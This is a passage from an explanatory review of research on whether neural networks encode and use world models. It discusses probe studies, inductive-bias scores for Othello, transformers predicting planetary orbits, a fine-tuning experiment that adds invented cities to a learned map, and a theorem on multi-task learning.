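Language models can also give a wrong answer while a probe reads the right one from their activations. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight names, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the names. The pairs were new each time, so no model could answer from its training data. Across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, a linear probe found the right task in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. When only the name in the question changed, the probe's answer tended to change to match, so the probe wasn't just detecting which tasks were on the list.

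They then pushed the activations towards the probe's answer whenever that answer differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested this way, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The edit also made between 3% and 36% of correct answers wrong, depending on the model. In a separate experiment on four smaller models, where the edit was always made at the same place, it corrected at most 18.9% of errors.

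Other work has found the same gap. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer was right in 73.9% of the cases that the model got wrong. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models encoded new meanings defined in a prompt but often failed to use them in simple tasks. The leading reasoning models of the time were also unreliable at one of these tasks, though the researchers couldn't examine their internal representations.

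*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows that a probe can find the right answer when a model errs even if that answer hasn't been lost on its way to the output. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1, and a model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −1 when 1 is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always answers 0 because that answer scores higher, and a probe on its activations could be right every time the model errs. But the score for answer 1 is also enough to work out the right answer, so the output scores still contain that information.

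They tested this on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters by training one decoder on its final activations and another on its output scores. On the questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the output-score decoder 18.1%, so the activations had no detectable advantage.

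## Do models use the state they encode when they learn a new task?

The tests so far examined each network on the task it had trained for, such as finding legal moves or driving to a destination. But people usually train a large model once and then adapt it to other work, hoping that what it learned about the world carries over. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper by Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and two colleagues, tests this by fine-tuning networks, which means training them further on a small new dataset. Most results were poor, even for a transformer trained on Othello.

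### Random labels for positions on a line

The test starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. If data could follow any pattern at all, no learning method would do better than another on average. A method that generalizes well from a few examples must therefore favour some patterns over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. A network with a world model should favour patterns that depend on the state.

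The simplest example in the paper is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it one step right (R), moves it one step left (L) or leaves it in place. The researchers train a network on random legal walks until its top prediction for the next move is always legal. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 walks, each marked with the label of its final position. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same trained network each time, and record the predictions of all 100 fine-tuned copies on new walks.

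The walks RR and RRRL both end at position 3, and RLR ends at position 2. A copy that answers from the position must give the same answer for RR and RRRL, whatever the labels are. A copy that answers from the last move would give the same answer for RR and RLR, and would often give different answers for RR and RRRL.

Write m(x) for a copy's answer to input x and φ(x) for the state that x leads to. The two scores are averages over copies and pairs of inputs:

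R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether a network gives the same answers to inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers to inputs in different states. They resemble the compression and distinction scores but apply to what a network learns next, not to what it already predicts. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner gives them different answers in only half of the datasets. The paper therefore rescales both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Random guesses for two positions would also differ half the time, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

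On the five-position line, training on walks raised a transformer's R-IB from 0.268 to 0.483 but lowered its D-IB from 0.742 to 0.677. An LSTM reached an R-IB of 0.782 and a D-IB of 0.921. Scores were high for a line of two positions and fell as the line got longer.

### The same test on Othello

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label. They compared networks trained on 20 million games with networks of the same design that started fine-tuning from random weights. Like RNNs and LSTMs, the newer Mamba designs carry a fixed-size memory along the sequence.

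| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on games | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored no better than the untrained one on R-IB and clearly worse on D-IB. The paper concludes that such models don't use the board as an inductive bias when they learn new tasks.

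The D-IB scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. All the test inputs come from 210 orderings of ten opening moves that lead to the same board, so the intermediate boards have many discs in common. A network that represents a board disc by disc tends to give similar outputs for similar boards. This tendency is sensible, but it lowers D-IB when the labels are random.

R-IB is more informative, because a copy that answered from the board alone would score 1. If the rescaling is linear, 0.703 means the copy gave different answers for two move sequences leading to the same board about 15% of the time. The comparison with the untrained transformer is harder to interpret. With random weights, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier moves, so the network may represent different orderings of the same moves similarly even before training.

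The paper also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board, and there the training on games clearly helped the transformer:

| Question | Untrained transformer, accuracy (%) | Trained on games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7 | 99.6 |

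The answers depend on which discs have flipped. Training on games cut the errors on the question about the whole board from 24.6% to 4.4%, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning did not use what the network had learned about the discs.

According to the paper, networks with better bias scores do better on these questions. It summarizes each network's scores as the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and lists the ratio's correlations with accuracy as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, but omits their signs. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations are almost the same size but negative, so networks with higher ratios did worse. The untrained RNN has an extreme ratio because its D-IB is 0.990, but the correlations stay negative without it. The scores therefore don't predict success on new tasks in the way the paper suggests.

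### Boards with the same legal moves

If the networks don't base their predictions on the full board, they may use something coarser. Many different boards allow the same next moves, and a network trained to predict the next move might not distinguish between them. To test this, the researchers computed D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second. Every other design also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves.

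The transformer does group boards with the same legal moves, but this explains little of its low D-IB. Its average D-IB over all pairs of boards was 0.624, almost the same as its D-IB on pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore have been rare, at most about 1% of the total. The transformer also failed to separate many boards with different legal moves.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned trained networks to write out the whole board. The Mamba models often got some discs wrong, but the resulting boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers infer that the models recover only "enough of" the board to work out the next move. Some of this agreement would occur even if the errors were random, because many discs have no effect on the current legal moves. A useful comparison would be real boards with the same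 number of discs changed at random.

The grouping suggests that researchers should score board probes separately on discs whose colour doesn't currently affect the next move, because average accuracy can hide errors on those discs. Othello-GPT can have few such errors, since the best linear probes read almost every square correctly. But a probe trained on many labelled boards can find the discs even if they account for only a small part of the activations. Fine-tuning on 100 examples is more likely to pick up whatever stands out most, which may be the set of legal moves. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that later training will use the encoded board.

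### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The paper's best-known experiment is about planets. Kepler described their orbits well enough to predict their positions, and Newton later explained those orbits by a force. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions. Each coordinate was a token representing one of 7,000 bins along an axis.

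The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating the last position would score about 0.998, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from doing that.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. As a control, they predicted forces by averaging the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities.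 The search recovered Newton's law from those predictions all five times.

All five samples came from one fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function. The search probably found a different poor formula for each sample because no short formula fits that function well. The paper instead describes the transformer as extrapolating as if it had a different law for each sample.

The control also had information that the transformer lacked. The stars were at least 500 times heavier than their planets, so a planet's mass barely affected its path. The transformer therefore couldn't work out the planet's mass, m₁, from the orbit, although its fine-tuning data included two known forces from each test orbit. A follow-up experiment mostly removes this problem by using pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can both be worked out from their motion. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r),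 which correctly falls with distance but is still the wrong law.

The researchers also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and the models had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompts didn't label the numbers as forces.

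### What led transformers to a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to three choices in the original training. One was to divide each axis into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The token vectors start out random and unrelated, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. When the researchers probed the original network's token vectors, they could read each coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that encodes position this poorly can't compute distances accurately, let alone 1/r².

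In small experiments with waves on a single axis, they measured how this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins divides the unexplained variation by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. But very coarse bins make the predictions less precise. The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers, so that nearby points have similar inputs from the start.

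When a network that uses plain coordinates predicts a long stretch of orbit, it takes its own earlier predictions as input, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to cope with these errors. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates beat bins for every amount of training data the researchers tried. Without noise, bins could do better when there was plenty of data, which may be why the original study preferred them.

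The remaining choice is the context length, the number of earlier positions that the network can use. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position x and acceleration a satisfy approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

So two positions and the acceleration are enough to find the next position. A network that sees 100 positions can also fit an ellipse through them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the force and the ellipse's dimensions from the network. With a context of two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the dimensions. With 100 positions, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the dimensions. The long context also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone favours Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse.

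These results show that design choices affect which description of an orbit a network encodes. They don't show whether the short-context network would pass the original test, because the researchers never fine-tuned it on forces. The high score for the force is also less surprising if we rearrange the equation to write the acceleration as roughly a weighted sum of three positions, two from the input and one that the network predicts. A linear probe could therefore read the components of the force from any accurate network that keeps those positions in its activations. A force read this way would hardly count as emergent by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

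Their setting is also simpler because every star pulls equally hard, whereas stars in the original data ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Two positions give a planet's place and speed but not the mass of its star, so a context of two would be too short for the original data.

### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reply instead that the test itself is at fault. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range.

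| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| fine-tuning of every layer | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The paper attributes the collapse to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. A planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from the neurons that fine-tuning changed most, while mass stayed as readable as before. The correlations for speed and distance fell by only about 0.15, so the paper's term "erasure" is too strong for that measurement.

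The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. In their experiments on fluids, Internò and colleagues trained the probes on examples from the broad pretraining data. If they did the same here, the probe was trained on forces for many kinds of star and the fine-tuned network on forces for only one. A fairer test would also train the probe on the narrow data. The table also has no result for an untrained transformer, so we can't tell whether all of the 0.91 comes from what the network learned.

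Fine-tuning can add information to a network as well as remove it. In the same paper, networks failed to learn a simulation of exploding stars, and a linear probe for the energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. Success after fine-tuning may therefore reflect something the network learned during the test.

### Adding cities that don't exist

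Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied fine-tuning in a network that clearly has a map. The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each named by a random number. A small six-layer transformer is given only questions and answers about the cities, never their coordinates. There are seven kinds of question: the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three cities, the area of a triangle, a perimeter, a compass direction, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross.

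After training on all seven kinds of question, the network answered each kind well. Even without a probe, plotting its city vectors along the directions in which they varied most showed a recognizable world map.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. If the network adds the new cities to its map, it should also be able to answer the other six kinds of question about them. Fine-tuning on angle questions generalized considerably to the other kinds, but fine-tuning on distance questions taught the network to answer only distance questions about Atlantis.

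When Park fine-tuned the network on every pair of question types, the pairs that included distance did worse than the better of their two types did alone. Park had expected each pair to do at least as well. When Park trained a linear probe on real cities and applied it to Atlantis, the errors were almost ten times larger after fine-tuning that included distance than after fine-tuning that didn't.

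A network that had Atlantis in its original training placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem. Park suggests that fine-tuning on distance stores the new cities in parts of the activations that the shared map doesn't use. One clue is that, among networks trained on only one kind of question, those trained on distance arranged their cities least like the rest. The similarity between these arrangements partly predicted how well fine-tuning on one kind of question spread to another. This evidence is a correlation in small networks, and Park doesn't claim to know the mechanism.

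Unlike the Othello and orbit tests, which train a model on new tasks in a world it has already learned, the experiment adds new places and keeps the tasks the same. But it shows that a network can have an orderly map and still learn new facts in a form that doesn't use that map.

### When many tasks recover the state

Park's network needed several kinds of question to form such a clear map. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves a theorem about why variety might help. Suppose the state is two bits, z₁ and z₂, each +1 or −1. A network could store both directly, or store z₁ and the product z₁z₂ and recover z₂ by multiplying them. Both encodings contain the whole state, but the first is simpler for a task whose answer is z₂, and the second is simpler for a task whose answer is z₁z₂.

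One measure of a function's complexity is its degree, the largest number of bits it has to multiply together. For a single task, a network never lowers the total degree by learning the state as a separate step. With many tasks it can, because they all use the same state and the degree of that step counts only once.

If the tasks are a uniform sample of all possible functions of the state, no complete encoding is simpler than another on average. But if low-degree tasks are even slightly overrepresented, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the solution with the lowest total degree stores each bit of the state separately. Only the order and signs of the bits remain undetermined.

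The theorem assumes that training finds this simplest solution and that some of the tasks are to output a single bit directly. Zhang and colleagues also show that a different network design can change which functions count as simple, and therefore which encoding the network learns. The theorem doesn't cover whether later fine-tuning will use that encoding.

It does help explain the mixed Othello results. The random labels in the bias test are a uniform sample of functions of the board, and for such functions a tidy encoding of the discs has no advantage over a scrambled one. Counting discs by colour is close to a simple sum over the squares, so a tidy encoding should help with that task. The trained transformer did much better on it than the untrained one.

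### A missing model or an unused one?

For Othello, the failure to transfer doesn't show that the world model is missing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed their network's predicted moves by editing the board state it encodes, so a network trained on random games can use an encoded board for its original task. The low R-IB shows that a similar network doesn't answer from the board alone after brief fine-tuning on random labels.

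Probes can read the force from the orbit network, but nobody has shown that the network uses the force, or even the planet's speed, to predict positions. It may instead rely on an ellipse, which also models the orbit but doesn't make the force readily available. Fine-tuning may have damaged what the network had encoded, but the experiments don't show that it had a usable form of Newton's law before fine-tuning.

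Some evidence also suggests that a well-encoded state helps later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and trained some of them to predict the cube's state as well. The networks from which probes could read the state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. The later training was also on solving cubes, so the result doesn't show that the state would help with an unrelated task.

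A reused model can do poorly on a new task because it lacks the state or because fine-tuning bypasses or damages it. The first problem requires changing the original training. For the second, broader data or freezing some of the layers might be enough.

An intervention could distinguish these cases in Othello. Researchers could fine-tune a network to predict which colour has more discs, then flip discs one at a time in its encoded board by editing its middle-layer activations, as Nanda and colleagues did. If the answer changed when the edits changed the majority, the network would be using the board it already encoded for the new task. If the answer stayed the same while the predicted moves still followed the edits, the network would be using other information to answer.
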